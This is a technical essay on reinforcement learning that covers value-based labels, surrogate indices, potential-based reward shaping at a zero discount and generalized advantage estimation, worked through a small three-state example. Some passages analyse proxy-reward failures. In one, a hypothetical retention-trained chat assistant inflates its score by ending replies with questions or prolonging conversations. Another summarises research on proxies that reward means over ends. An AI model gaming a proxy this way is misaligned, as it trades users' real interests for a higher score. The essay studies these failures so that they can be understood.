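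In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) consider bias more harmful than variance. Variance raises the number of samples a learner needs, but bias can lead it to a poor policy even with unlimited samples. Their method blends the two kinds of label.

*Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a stronger statement from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that bias and a lasting dependence on the quality of the approximation enter "only through bootstrapping". That statement is about methods that use the value estimate only as a baseline to subtract from real returns. When the estimate is the reward, a network too simple to represent Q^π gives wrong scores even under Monte Carlo regression. Bootstrapping adds further error by putting the network's mistakes into its training labels.

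It can also make training unstable. Suppose an estimate has one adjustable number, w, and values one state at w and the next at 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. If the data contain only steps from the first state to the second, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. Raising w toward this target also raises the second state's value, which moves the target further away. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so w grows from 1 to about 2,200 after a hundred updates.

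Data on what follows the second state would prevent this, because updates from that data move w toward zero faster than the other updates increase it. A log from the policy that the estimate describes would contain such data, but a log from a different policy might not. Sutton proved that temporal-difference learning converges on average for a linear estimate that can set every state's value independently, given a small enough step size and data from the process itself. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees once the values no longer fit in a table.

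Jiang and colleagues chose Monte Carlo labels because they consider temporal-difference learning computationally demanding and potentially unstable for language models, and they expect the noise in the returns to be tolerable when conversations have a reasonable number of turns. This choice requires fresh logs from the current policy in each round.

### The label sets the horizon

Let g be the discount factor inside the estimate, as distinct from the learner's own, which stays at zero. As long as the policy behind the estimate invests again in B, investing in A scores

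g × g × 10 = 10g².

Cashing scores 2 and investing scores 10g², so the learner invests when g is greater than about 0.447. Raising g from 0.44 to 0.45, with the rest of the training unchanged, raises the score for investing from 1.94 to 2.03 and switches the learner from cashing to investing. In B, where the payoff is one step closer, investing scores 10g and beats cashing once g exceeds 0.1. For any g between 0.1 and 0.447, the learner would invest if it started in B but cash if it started in A.

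The further away a payoff is, the higher the discount factor g must be for the delayed payoff to be worth more than an immediate alternative. If the payoff is five times as large as the alternative and k steps away, g must exceed the k-th root of 0.2, which is about 0.85 for ten steps and 0.98 for ninety.

Schulman and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a discount factor of γ drops effects delayed by much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.99 covers about a hundred steps. Their problem definition counts later rewards in full, but they discount them to reduce noise. Their horizon is therefore partly a statistical compromise, and the discount biases the estimate even if the value function is perfectly accurate. An engineer who lowers γ to get a less noisy estimate also trains the policy to give less weight to later rewards.

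A label can also stop after a fixed number of steps. Barto, Sutton and Watkins call the sum of the next n discounted rewards the n-step truncated return. On the path through A, B and C, the label for investing in A is 0 with a window of one or two rewards and 8.1 with a window of three, so the learner invests only if the window includes the third reward. With a discount, a large enough payoff can make up for the delay. At g = 0.4, the learner would invest if C paid more than 12.5. With a window of two, it would cash however much C paid, because the label leaves out that reward.

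The remedy for a short window is to add the estimated value of the state at its end:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 2 and the correct value of 10 for C, the label for investing in A is again 8.1, although it uses only two rewards. Temporal-difference learning is the case n = 1, and Monte Carlo regression extends n to the end of the episode. The largest error in the expected labels is at most γⁿ times the largest error in V, so even a bad estimate improves. Bootstrapping therefore lets the engineer compute a label after n steps while still accounting for later rewards.

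The retention predictor has nothing added at the end of its window, so the company has to wait the full 90 days for each label. By then the company may have replaced the assistant that produced the data.

### Predicting the long term from early signs

Economists and medical researchers have the same difficulty with outcomes that take years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets to get around it. One comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment and what happened to them soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. The other records the same early outcomes and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. From the second dataset they estimate the surrogate index, which is the expected long-term outcome Y given the early outcomes S and the person's characteristics X before treatment:

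μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then apply this function to everyone in the experiment and compare the results for the treated and the untreated. For example, if early test scores predict graduation, the index weights each score by how well it predicts graduation, and the estimated effect of smaller classes on graduation is their effect on the weighted total.

"The Surrogate Index" tests the method on a job-training experiment in California, where nine years of real outcomes were available for comparison. The test set aside the long-term outcomes in Riverside and the treatment records at three other sites. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data came close to the measured long-term effect on employment in Riverside. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. As in Sutton's board game, the estimate is more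 precise because it leaves out later luck, which here means whatever luck people had after the sixth quarter.

The method needs three conditions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, given X. The link between early and late outcomes must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third condition, surrogacy, requires that

W is independent of Y, given S and X,

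where W is the treatment. Once we know someone's early outcomes and characteristics, learning whether they received the treatment must not improve the prediction of the long-term outcome.

Reinforcement learning similarly requires that, once we know the present state, the earlier states and actions don't help to predict the future. In the three-state problem, for example, B is worth 9 however the learner got there. The value of the next state, V(s′), works as a surrogate index because it is the expected long-term outcome given the situation soon after an action. But a state must be sufficient for every action at every step, whereas surrogacy only has to hold for one treatment and one outcome at one time of measurement.

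Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements miss. Smaller classes, for instance, may raise later earnings through social skills that tests don't measure. It also fails if something unmeasured affects both the early and the late outcomes. Suppose half of a chat assistant's users are enthusiasts, who send ten messages in their first week and stay for 90 days with probability 0.9. The others send two messages and stay with probability 0.3. Sending messages has no effect on staying. An index fitted to these users gives 0.9 for ten messages and 0.3 for two. If a new assistant gets everyone to send ten messages by ending every reply with a question, the index predicts that 90% will stay, but the true figure is still 60%.

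If the questions also annoy people, retention falls while the index rises. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this case, known as the surrogate paradox. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks predict purchases when the ads are informative, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because clickbait raises clicks without raising interest. They generally recommend using several early measurements rather than one.

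Two separate datasets cannot show that surrogacy is false, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome. A company that logs everything can check after 90 days whether knowing the reply still improves the prediction once the early behavior is known. If it does, the early behavior is not an adequate surrogate.

Comparability also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. A surrogate index relies on early outcomes leading to late ones as they did in the past, just as Q^π relies on the learner returning to the old policy after one action. This is a reasonable assumption when only a single reply changes, but not when a new assistant keeps answering the same user for months. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that earlier work mostly used surrogates to estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments, such as a job-training program, and proposes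 a separate framework for treatments that continue.

Field evidence suggests that the choice of label changes the resulting policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for targeting a company's subscribers. Rules learned from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice, but a rule learned from a surrogate index did. The study also compared the index-based rule with one learned from actual 18-month revenue, but that comparison included too few subscribers to be precise.

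### The estimate has to respond to the action

An accurate long-term forecast is useless as a reward if it doesn't depend on the action being rewarded. A predictor that uses only what the company knew about the user before the reply gives every candidate reply the same score, so it can't be used to train the model to choose better ones. In the three-state problem, this would mean rewarding both actions in state A, cashing and investing, with V*(A) = 8.1. That is the correct long-term value of A, but a zero-discount learner would not learn to choose investing over cashing.

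The estimate can take the action as an input, which makes it an estimate of Q(s, a). It can also score the situation after the action, so that the action affects the score through its immediate effects. The 1983 critic worked this way, which was possible because the cart actually moved after each push. A surrogate index does too, since the treatment changes the early outcomes that the index takes as input. Scoring candidate replies this way before any user has answered them would require predicting the user's next message, just as one-step lookahead requires predicting the next state.

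Even when the estimate takes the reply as an input, it may barely change with the reply. Suppose each user stays with a probability of about 60%, and that probability is one percentage point higher after one kind of reply than after another. A predictor that ignores the reply and predicts the midpoint is off by half a point, which adds 0.000025 to its average squared error. The randomness in whether a given user stays adds about 0.24, nearly ten thousand times as much. Ordinary measures of accuracy would therefore barely change if the predictor ignored the reply, even though only the predicted difference between replies can guide the choice of reply. To detect a one-point difference at two standard errors, the company would need about 19,000 conversations with each kind of reply. This may partly explain why the retention predictions for Ash, the mental-health chatbot, barely differed between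 candidate replies.

An estimated effect of an action can also be spurious. If human support agents offer discounts mainly to customers who sound ready to leave, discounts will correlate with low retention in the logs, and a predictor without access to the tone of the call will score discounts as harmful. Athey and colleagues' first condition rules this out by requiring that treatment be as good as random given the recorded characteristics. A chat model can meet this condition more easily than a human agent. If the model chose its replies based only on the conversation, and the estimate takes the whole conversation as its state, any remaining variation in the replies comes from random sampling. Jiang and colleagues' setup has this property if the model had no other information about the user.

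## What does reward shaping theory say about a zero discount?

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task to speed up learning. An engineer can use an estimate of state value for this by rewarding each action for the change in value it causes. The main theorem of reward shaping shows that extra rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, even if the "value" is an arbitrary function of the state. But the proof assumes that the learner keeps its original discount, so it doesn't cover shaping the reward and then setting the discount to zero. At a discount of zero, the best policies depend on which function the engineer chose.

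### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards can change which behavior is best. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment with a program that learned to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

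The remedy is to charge the learner for moving away as much as it earned by approaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and add this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that a policy is optimal for the reward r + F with discount γ exactly when it is optimal for r with discount γ. To see why, add up the shaped rewards over n steps:

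[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[rₙ₋₁ + γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The learner gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves. The same happens in every later state, so only the first and last potentials survive. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last potential fades to nothing as n grows. This leaves, for every policy π,

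shaped value of s = V^π(s) − Φ(s).

The difference depends on the starting state but not on the policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Action values also fall by Φ(s), which leaves every advantage unchanged. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* note that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays equally close to optimal, and they credit Evan Porteus with a similar result from 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the problem, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy optimal.

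The theorem holds even for very bad potentials. In the three-state example, suppose Φ is 20 in B and 0 everywhere else. In B, the shaped reward is 1 − 20 = −19 for cashing now, 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 for waiting, and −20 for investing. A learner with a discount of 0.9 still invests, because the 10 it collects in C, discounted to 9, brings its total to −20 + 9 = −11. Waiting forever would give −2 at every step, for a discounted total of −20.

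### Episodes that end

If training stops each run after a fixed number of steps H, the last potential term, γᴴΦ(s_H), does not shrink to zero. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) studies this term, which depends on the state where the run ends and therefore on the policy.

With a potential of 20 in B, a learner that starts there and waits until the cutoff gets a shaped return of 20 × 0.9ᴴ − 20. For H = 7 this is about −10.4, which is better than the −11 for investing, so even a learner with the right discount waits. For H = 8 it is about −11.4, so the learner invests. Canonaco and colleagues proved that a late enough cutoff always preserves the optimal policy. The cutoff has to be later when the largest potential is higher or the gap between the best and second-best policies is narrower.

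The usual fix is to set the potential of the last state in each run to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no transition follows the last state, so its potential would otherwise never be subtracted. With this fix, waiting until the cutoff gives −20 and investing gives −11, for any limit that allows the two steps needed to invest and collect.

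### What the potential does at the original discount

If the potential cannot change the best policy, it can only affect how quickly the learner finds that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) analyzes this effect for Q-learning, an algorithm that moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The paper compares two learners that have the same experiences. One starts from a table of values Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. Each experience changes both tables by the same amount.

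With Φ = V*, for example, the unshaped learner starts with a value of 8.1 for both actions in A. If it tries cashing, with a step size of 1, the value of cashing falls by 6.1 to 2. In the shaped learner, that value starts at 0 and also falls by 6.1, to −6.1. Investing changes neither learner's values. The two learners also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between action values within a state. Greedy choice and the common ways of adding random exploration to it meet this condition.

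In Q-learning, a potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess at the values, which the learner gradually corrects with experience. A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once.

Canonaco and colleagues give a similar result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In these methods, shaping amounts to subtracting Φ(s) from the return as a baseline, which changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

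### The same reward at a discount of zero

Suppose the engineer now sets the learner's discount to zero and leaves the γ inside the shaping term alone. The sum stops after its first term, so the expected reward for an action is

r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The term Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't affect which action the learner chooses. The learner therefore maximizes r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)], which is one-step lookahead with Φ as the value estimate. Its objective includes the potential of the next state but ignores the following step, when that potential is subtracted.

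This is the leftover term from a run of length one. It introduces bias in short episodes, but a zero-discount learner has no other information about the future. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every one-step episode would leave the learner with the raw reward, and it would cash in A.

With the bad potential from before, the zero-discount learner in B compares rewards of 1 for cashing, 18 for waiting and 0 for investing. It waits forever and earns nothing, although the same rewards led a learner with a discount of 0.9 to invest.

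Wiewiora's equivalence also fails, because it requires the same discount in the update and the shaping term. A zero-discount learner that starts from V* without shaping soon replaces its initial values in A with the raw rewards, 2 for cashing and 0 for investing, so it cashes. A zero-discount learner that receives the shaping rewards for Φ = V* settles on −6.1 for cashing and 0 for investing, so it invests.

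The zero-discount learner behaves optimally if r + γE[Φ(s′)] is highest for an action that also has the highest Q*. When all actions in a state give the same immediate reward and each leads to a known next state, Φ only needs to rank the next states as V* does. When immediate rewards differ, how far apart Φ puts the next states also matters. For example, the values of the policy that always cashes rank B and C correctly, but a learner that uses these values as its potential still cashes at A, as in the first round of policy iteration.

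The potential should also use the original problem's discount. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) builds potentials from planning heuristics, which estimate how many steps remain to a goal. If each step costs 1 and γ = 0.9, a state 20 steps from the goal has a value of about −8.8, compared with −20 without discounting. Even a perfect step count needs correction, so the paper discounts the heuristics before using them.

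In the three-state problem, if undiscounted values were used as the potential, waiting would again tie with investing in B, and a zero-discount learner could wait forever. Investing would still be better for a learner that keeps its discount of 0.9.

Recent work with learned potentials relies on keeping the original discount. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, asked a small image-and-text model which of two pictures showed more progress toward a robot's goal, and fitted a potential to the answers. An earlier method used this kind of function directly as the reward, so mistakes in the answers could lead to a worse policy. When the function is used as a potential and the discount is unchanged, it can slow learning but cannot change which policies are best. This let Müller and Kudenko use a smaller, less accurate model.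 They also kept the potential below 0.9 so that the step that reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1, would still be rewarding after the potential of the previous state is subtracted.

A zero-discount learner has no such protection. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes shaping, which supplements the task reward, from methods that replace it. At a discount of zero, a potential-based reward is closer to a replacement, because the task reward covers only the current step and Φ replaces all later rewards.

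### The shaped rewards when the potential is V*

The best choice of potential is V*. The table shows the resulting rewards in the three-state problem, where V* is 0 after the problem ends.

| State | Action | r | + 0.9 × V*(next state) | − V*(state) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash | 2 | 0 | −8.1 | −6.1 |
| A | invest | 0 | 8.1 | −8.1 | 0 |
| B | cash | 1 | 0 | −9 | −8 |
| B | wait | 0 | 8.1 | −9 | −0.9 |
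| B | invest | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| C | collect | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The shaped rewards equal the advantages under the best policy, as they do in any problem, because r + γE[V*(s′)] is Q*.

The highest reward in every state is 0, so no policy can have a shaped return above 0. A policy reaches 0 if it always takes an action with a reward of 0, and it gets a negative reward whenever it does otherwise. This is true at any learner's discount, so the best plan is to invest, invest and collect whether the discount is 0, 0.5 or 1. Waiting in B always has a reward of −0.9, because the original discount is already part of the reward. If V*(s) were not subtracted, the result would still hold at a discount of zero, but generally not for a learner that looks ahead.

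The telescoping sum now also gives the exact loss of any policy. Since the shaped return is V^π(s₀) − V*(s₀), a policy falls short of the optimum by

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = −E[Adv*(s₀, a₀) + γAdv*(s₁, a₁) + γ²Adv*(s₂, a₂) + …],

where Adv* is the advantage under the best policy and the actions come from π. A learner that invests in A and then cashes in B has shaped rewards of 0 and −8. Its loss is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which matches the difference between 8.1 and the 0.9 it actually earns.

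Using V* as the potential requires already having the solution to the problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this circular and instead uses the learner's current value estimate, so the potential changes as the learner improves.

Human judgments may be another source of such rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers reward models fit to people's choices between two pieces of behavior. Developers usually assume that people prefer the behavior that collected more reward. If people instead prefer the behavior with better decisions, the fitted model approximates the optimal advantage, and the developers unintentionally end up with a reward shaped by V*.

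This would explain a puzzling feature of how companies fine-tuned chat models such as ChatGPT. They treated each reply as a separate decision, which amounts to a discount of zero, although conversations have many turns. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the reward model measures ordinary reward, but correct if it measures the optimal advantage. The explanation holds only if raters judge how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, assuming the best possible replies follow. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that optimal advantage fits human preferences better than reward does. But the experiments in the 2023 paper used small grid worlds and synthetic preferences, so they don't show how people rate chat replies.

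A fitted model also has errors, so its highest score in a state will rarely be exactly 0. Knox and colleagues corrected this in 90 grid worlds by subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there, which doesn't change a zero-discount learner's choices. After the correction, a greedy policy and a policy trained to maximize the sum of scores performed identically.

### Between zero and the original discount

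If the potential is only a rough guess at V*, the learner can look ahead a little and rely on the potential for the rest. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, let it add up k shaped rewards. The telescoping sum turns these into

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀).

A window of k = 1 is zero-discount training, and an unlimited window is the original problem. With the values of "always cash" as the potential, a learner in A with k = 1 chooses to cash. With k = 2, it compares 2 for cashing with 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for investing twice, so it invests. Sun and colleagues proved that one step is enough if the potential is exactly V*, and that a less accurate potential needs a longer window. They describe a theorem in Andrew Ng's 2003 dissertation as perhaps the closest earlier result. The theorem shows that a designer who shapes the reward with a potential close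 to V* can lower the discount with little loss in performance.

Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning, the method of Cheng and colleagues, lowers the discount gradually instead. Its reward is r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] and its discount is λγ, where h is the guess at V*. For every λ, the method has the same best policies as using the shaped reward r + γh(s′) − h(s) with discount λγ. The shaping theorem applies because the two rewards differ only by a potential-based term at that discount. Cheng and colleagues preferred their version because it keeps values on the same scale as in the original problem.

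Suppose h again consists of the values of "always cash". In B, investing is best for every λ and is worth 9. In A, investing is worth

(1 − λ) × 0.9 × 1 + λ × 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 + 7.2λ,

which exceeds the 2 for cashing once λ is above about 0.153. The learner's discount is then only 0.14, far below the 0.447 that it would need to invest without any guess at V*.

Cheng and colleagues split the loss of any policy π into two parts. Let W stand for values in the modified problem, d₀ for the starting states and d^π for the average mix of states that π visits, with later visits discounted by γ. Then V*(d₀) − V^π(d₀) = regret + bias, where

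regret = λ[W*(d₀) − W^π(d₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [W*(d^π) − W^π(d^π)]

bias = V*(d₀) − W*(d₀) + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × E[h(s′) − W*(s′)].

The regret measures how far π falls short of optimal in the modified problem, and more training can reduce it. The bias comes from changing the problem. It is zero for every λ if h = V*, because the modified problem then has the same values as the original.

The bias can also be zero when the guess is wrong. With the "always cash" guess and λ = 0, the best policy in the modified problem cashes in A. It has no regret, so its entire loss of 8.1 − 2 = 6.1 is bias. At λ = 0.5, the best policy invests. The modified problem undervalues A by 3.6, but the second part of the bias is −3.6 because h undervalues B by 8. The two parts cancel, and the bias is zero, as it must be for a policy that earns the full 8.1.

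### Training on the states the policy visits

The regret formula also implies that a zero-discount learner has to perform well on average across all the states its policy visits. At λ = 0 the term for the starting states disappears, leaving the average shortfall over the visited states, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

With h = V*, the learner that invests in A and cashes in B chooses perfectly in A, the only starting state, so an engineer who trained and tested only on starting states would miss its loss. B makes up 0.09 of the learner's discounted visits, and the shortfall there is 8. The average shortfall is therefore 0.72, and multiplying by 10 gives the full loss of 7.2.

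In Cheng and colleagues' method, the learner therefore collects experience over runs as long as the original discount requires, and uses the lower discount only to update the policy. The equivalent for a chat assistant is to train on opening messages and also on later turns, which its own replies have influenced.

Whether the learner finds the best policy also depends on which policy the guessed values come from. Cheng and colleagues give an example with a chain of ten states, where the learner starts in the third and can move left or right until it reaches either end. They compared guesses taken from a random policy and from a short-sighted one. The random policy earned less reward from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain in the same way as V*. The learner found the best policy at λ = 0.5 and even lower with the random policy's values, but with the short-sighted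 policy's values it failed at λ = 0.5 and succeeded only as λ approached 1.

For the same reason, some errors in the guess matter more than others. Cheng and colleagues bound the bias by how much h underestimates V* along the best policy's path and how much it overestimates the values of the modified problem along the learner's own path. If h equals the actual values of some policy, it never overestimates in this sense, so only the underestimation along the best policy's path matters. Cheng and colleagues recommend estimating h from a limited log with methods that tend to underestimate values where data are scarce.

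### Generalized advantage estimation

A common method for training policies already uses shaped rewards with a lower discount, though its usual description doesn't mention shaping. Generalized advantage estimation, the blend of short and long labels that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is the shaped reward with Φ = V, where V is a learned estimate of the current policy's values. The method scores an action by the sum

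δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Schulman and colleagues point out that this is the return from the shaped reward at a discount of γλ. At λ = 1, the sum telescopes into the actual return minus V(s₀), so V is only a baseline. At λ = 0, only δ₀ remains, and the method trains with a discount of zero on a reward shaped by the learned V.

If V is exact, ignoring the later terms loses nothing on average, because each later δ has an expected value of zero while the learner follows its current policy, whatever the first action was. The action's entire expected effect is in δ₀, and the later terms add only noise. If V is wrong, the later terms also contain corrections, which a low λ discards.

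The later terms also matter when a run departs from the current policy. Suppose the current policy always cashes, V is exact for it, and exploration produces a run that invests twice. The errors are δ₀ = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 in A, δ₁ = 9 − 1 = 8 in B, and 0 in C. Investing in A scores −1.1 + 7.2λ and cashing scores 0, so investing scores higher once λ exceeds 0.153, the same threshold as in Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning. At λ = 0, the learner needs a second round to switch to investing in A, as in policy iteration.

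### How low the discount went in practice

In experiments with simulated robots, both methods worked best with λ well above 0. Schulman and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart and trained two- and four-legged robots to walk. The best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for the pole, averaged over 21 runs, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the two-legged robot. For the four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 worked better than λ = 0. They found that λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor performance, but they acknowledged that other groups had made similar one-step methods work on problems with fewer dimensions through careful tuning.

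Cheng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 random seeds for each setting. For four of the tasks, they fitted h by Monte Carlo regression to data from partly trained policies. For the fifth, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, they based h on the remaining distance. They usually started with a lower λ and raised it toward 1 during training.

The method generally learned faster than the standard algorithm it was built on, most clearly on the reaching task. The gain was small for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and on a swimming task the method may have settled on a worse solution. Lowering the discount with h = 0 did not help, so the improvement depended on the information in h. Ordinary shaping at the full discount did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest that shaping changed the scale of the values, to which the algorithm is sensitive,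 and that the algorithm received no information indicating that it could plan over a shorter horizon.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule kept λ almost constant at 0.95, and performance dropped when λ exceeded 0.98. If the original discount were 0.99, for example, λ = 0.95 would lower it to about 0.94 and shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17, which is still far longer than one step.

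These results date from 2015 and 2021 and come from small networks with imperfect value estimates. With an exact V*, the bias would be zero at every λ, and λ = 0 would be the easiest problem to solve. The preference for high λ therefore reflects the quality of those estimates, and a better predictor could justify a lower λ.

Later work has mostly kept some way of looking ahead. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) leaves γ unchanged in the shaping term but trains with a smaller discount at first and gradually raises it to γ. The learner relies on the potential while the environment is new to it, and its final policy is optimal for the original problem even if the potential was imperfect. The negotiating chat agents of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, keep the learner's discount at zero and refit their value estimate after each round. Bahrpeyma lists as an open problem how the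 learner's stability relates to the speed at which a potential changes during training.

Shaping with V is also a model for rewarding individual reasoning steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) considers a language model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step. In the ideal case, the potential would be any increasing function of V, the value of the proof so far. A step would then earn a positive reward while the proof remains valid, a negative reward at the first error, and no reward after that. Because the true V is unknown, the paper uses this only as a guide for designing step rewards and claims no guarantee of optimality. An increasing function of V would also suit a zero-discount learner, at least for steps that do not finish the proof. Such steps have no immediate reward before shaping and lead to a predictable next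 state, so the learner only needs to rank the resulting proof states correctly.

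## What goes wrong if value is rewarded and the learner still looks ahead?

A value estimate already includes the rewards that will follow an action, so a learner that adds up these estimates over several steps counts the same future rewards more than once. This makes the learner prefer staying in a promising state to collecting the payoff, because it receives the high estimate again at every step it stays there.

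### Counting the same payoff twice

Suppose the three-state learner receives Q* as its reward, but an engineer sets the learner's discount to 0.9 instead of zero. Investing in B earns a reward of 9. Collecting in C one step later earns 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the total is 18. The true return is only 9. The total counts the payment in C twice, first as a prediction in B and again when the learner collects it.

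Waiting in B scores 8.1 and leaves the learner in B, where it can score 8.1 again. Waiting forever therefore scores

8.1 + 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.81 × 8.1 + … = 8.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 81.

Starting from A, the learner compares 2 for cashing with 8.1 + 0.9 × 81 = 81 for investing, so it moves to B and stays there. Its true return is 0, which is worse than the 2 that a short-sighted learner gets from the raw reward.

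Each 8.1 is the correct value of waiting once and then following the best policy. But the learner never switches to the best policy, because waiting again always scores higher.

With a discount of zero, the learner compares 9 for investing with 8.1 for waiting, so it invests. For an intermediate learner's discount d, investing scores 9 + 10d and waiting forever scores 8.1/(1 − d). The two are equal at d ≈ 0.354, and above that the learner waits.

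Double counting also distorts choices when there is no state to wait in. If a learner with discount γ follows the best policy and adds up Q* along the way, its expected total is

E[r₀ + 2γr₁ + 3γ²r₂ + 4γ³r₃ + …],

so it counts a reward k steps away k + 1 times. At γ = 0.9, a payment of 1 adds 1 to the total if it comes immediately and about 3.9 if it comes eight steps later. Offered a choice between the two, the learner would take the later payment.

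The retention-trained assistant would have the same problem if its developers added up its scores over a conversation. Suppose a reply that settles the user's question ends the conversation with a predicted retention of 0.8, while a reply that leaves something open scores 0.6 and prompts another message. With a discount factor of zero, the first reply scores higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, two replies that score 0.6 each total 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, so prolonging the conversation by even one turn scores higher than settling the question immediately.

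### Why the optimal advantage is safe

The optimal advantage, Q* minus V*, avoids the double counting because it gives the learner a reward of −9 for every step it spends in B. At a discount of 0.9, waiting forever then totals −9, while investing and collecting total 0. The table shows the learner's true return from A with each kind of reward.

| Reward | True return, learner's discount 0 | True return, learner's discount 0.9 |
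|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2 | 8.1 |
| Q* | 8.1 | 0 |
| Optimal advantage | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The last row corresponds to shaping with V*. Knox and colleagues prove the same result for any reward whose maximum over actions is 0 in every state. Looking ahead then does no harm, but it is unnecessary because the learner could take the action with the highest reward.

### A small share of value can be enough

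A reward can be mostly right and still contain some value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes this as confusing instrumental goals (means) with terminal goals (ends). If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, an assistant might conclude that they enjoy vegetables and cook more of them, when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

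In their definition, a proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with V* to degree β if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which do not change the preferred policy in their setting. At β = 1, the proxy is pure value. Their learner maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so V* measures how much better or worse a starting state is relative to the best long-run average.

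Their example also has three states, with rewards that depend only on the state.

- The common state pays 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal costs 1 per step. The learner can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal pays M and sends the learner back to the common state.

For M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full round takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. This is the best policy. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives −1 per step.

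The values of the three states are about 0, 16.8 and 18.9, up to a constant. With β = 0.13, the proxy rewards are 0, 1.31 and 19.9. Under the proxy, a full round earns about 1.24 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31. The best policy for the proxy is therefore the worst for the true reward, even though the proxy puts 87% of its weight on the true reward. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a β of about 0.2% is enough to cause this.

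Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any degree of conflation if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof covers every case with ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². These bounds are conservative. For β = 0.13 they require M above 530, although 20 was enough in the calculation above.

The running example is about as fragile. If the reward mixes r and Q* and the learner's discount is 0.9, waiting in B yields a higher return than investing once Q* makes up more than one eighth of the mixture.

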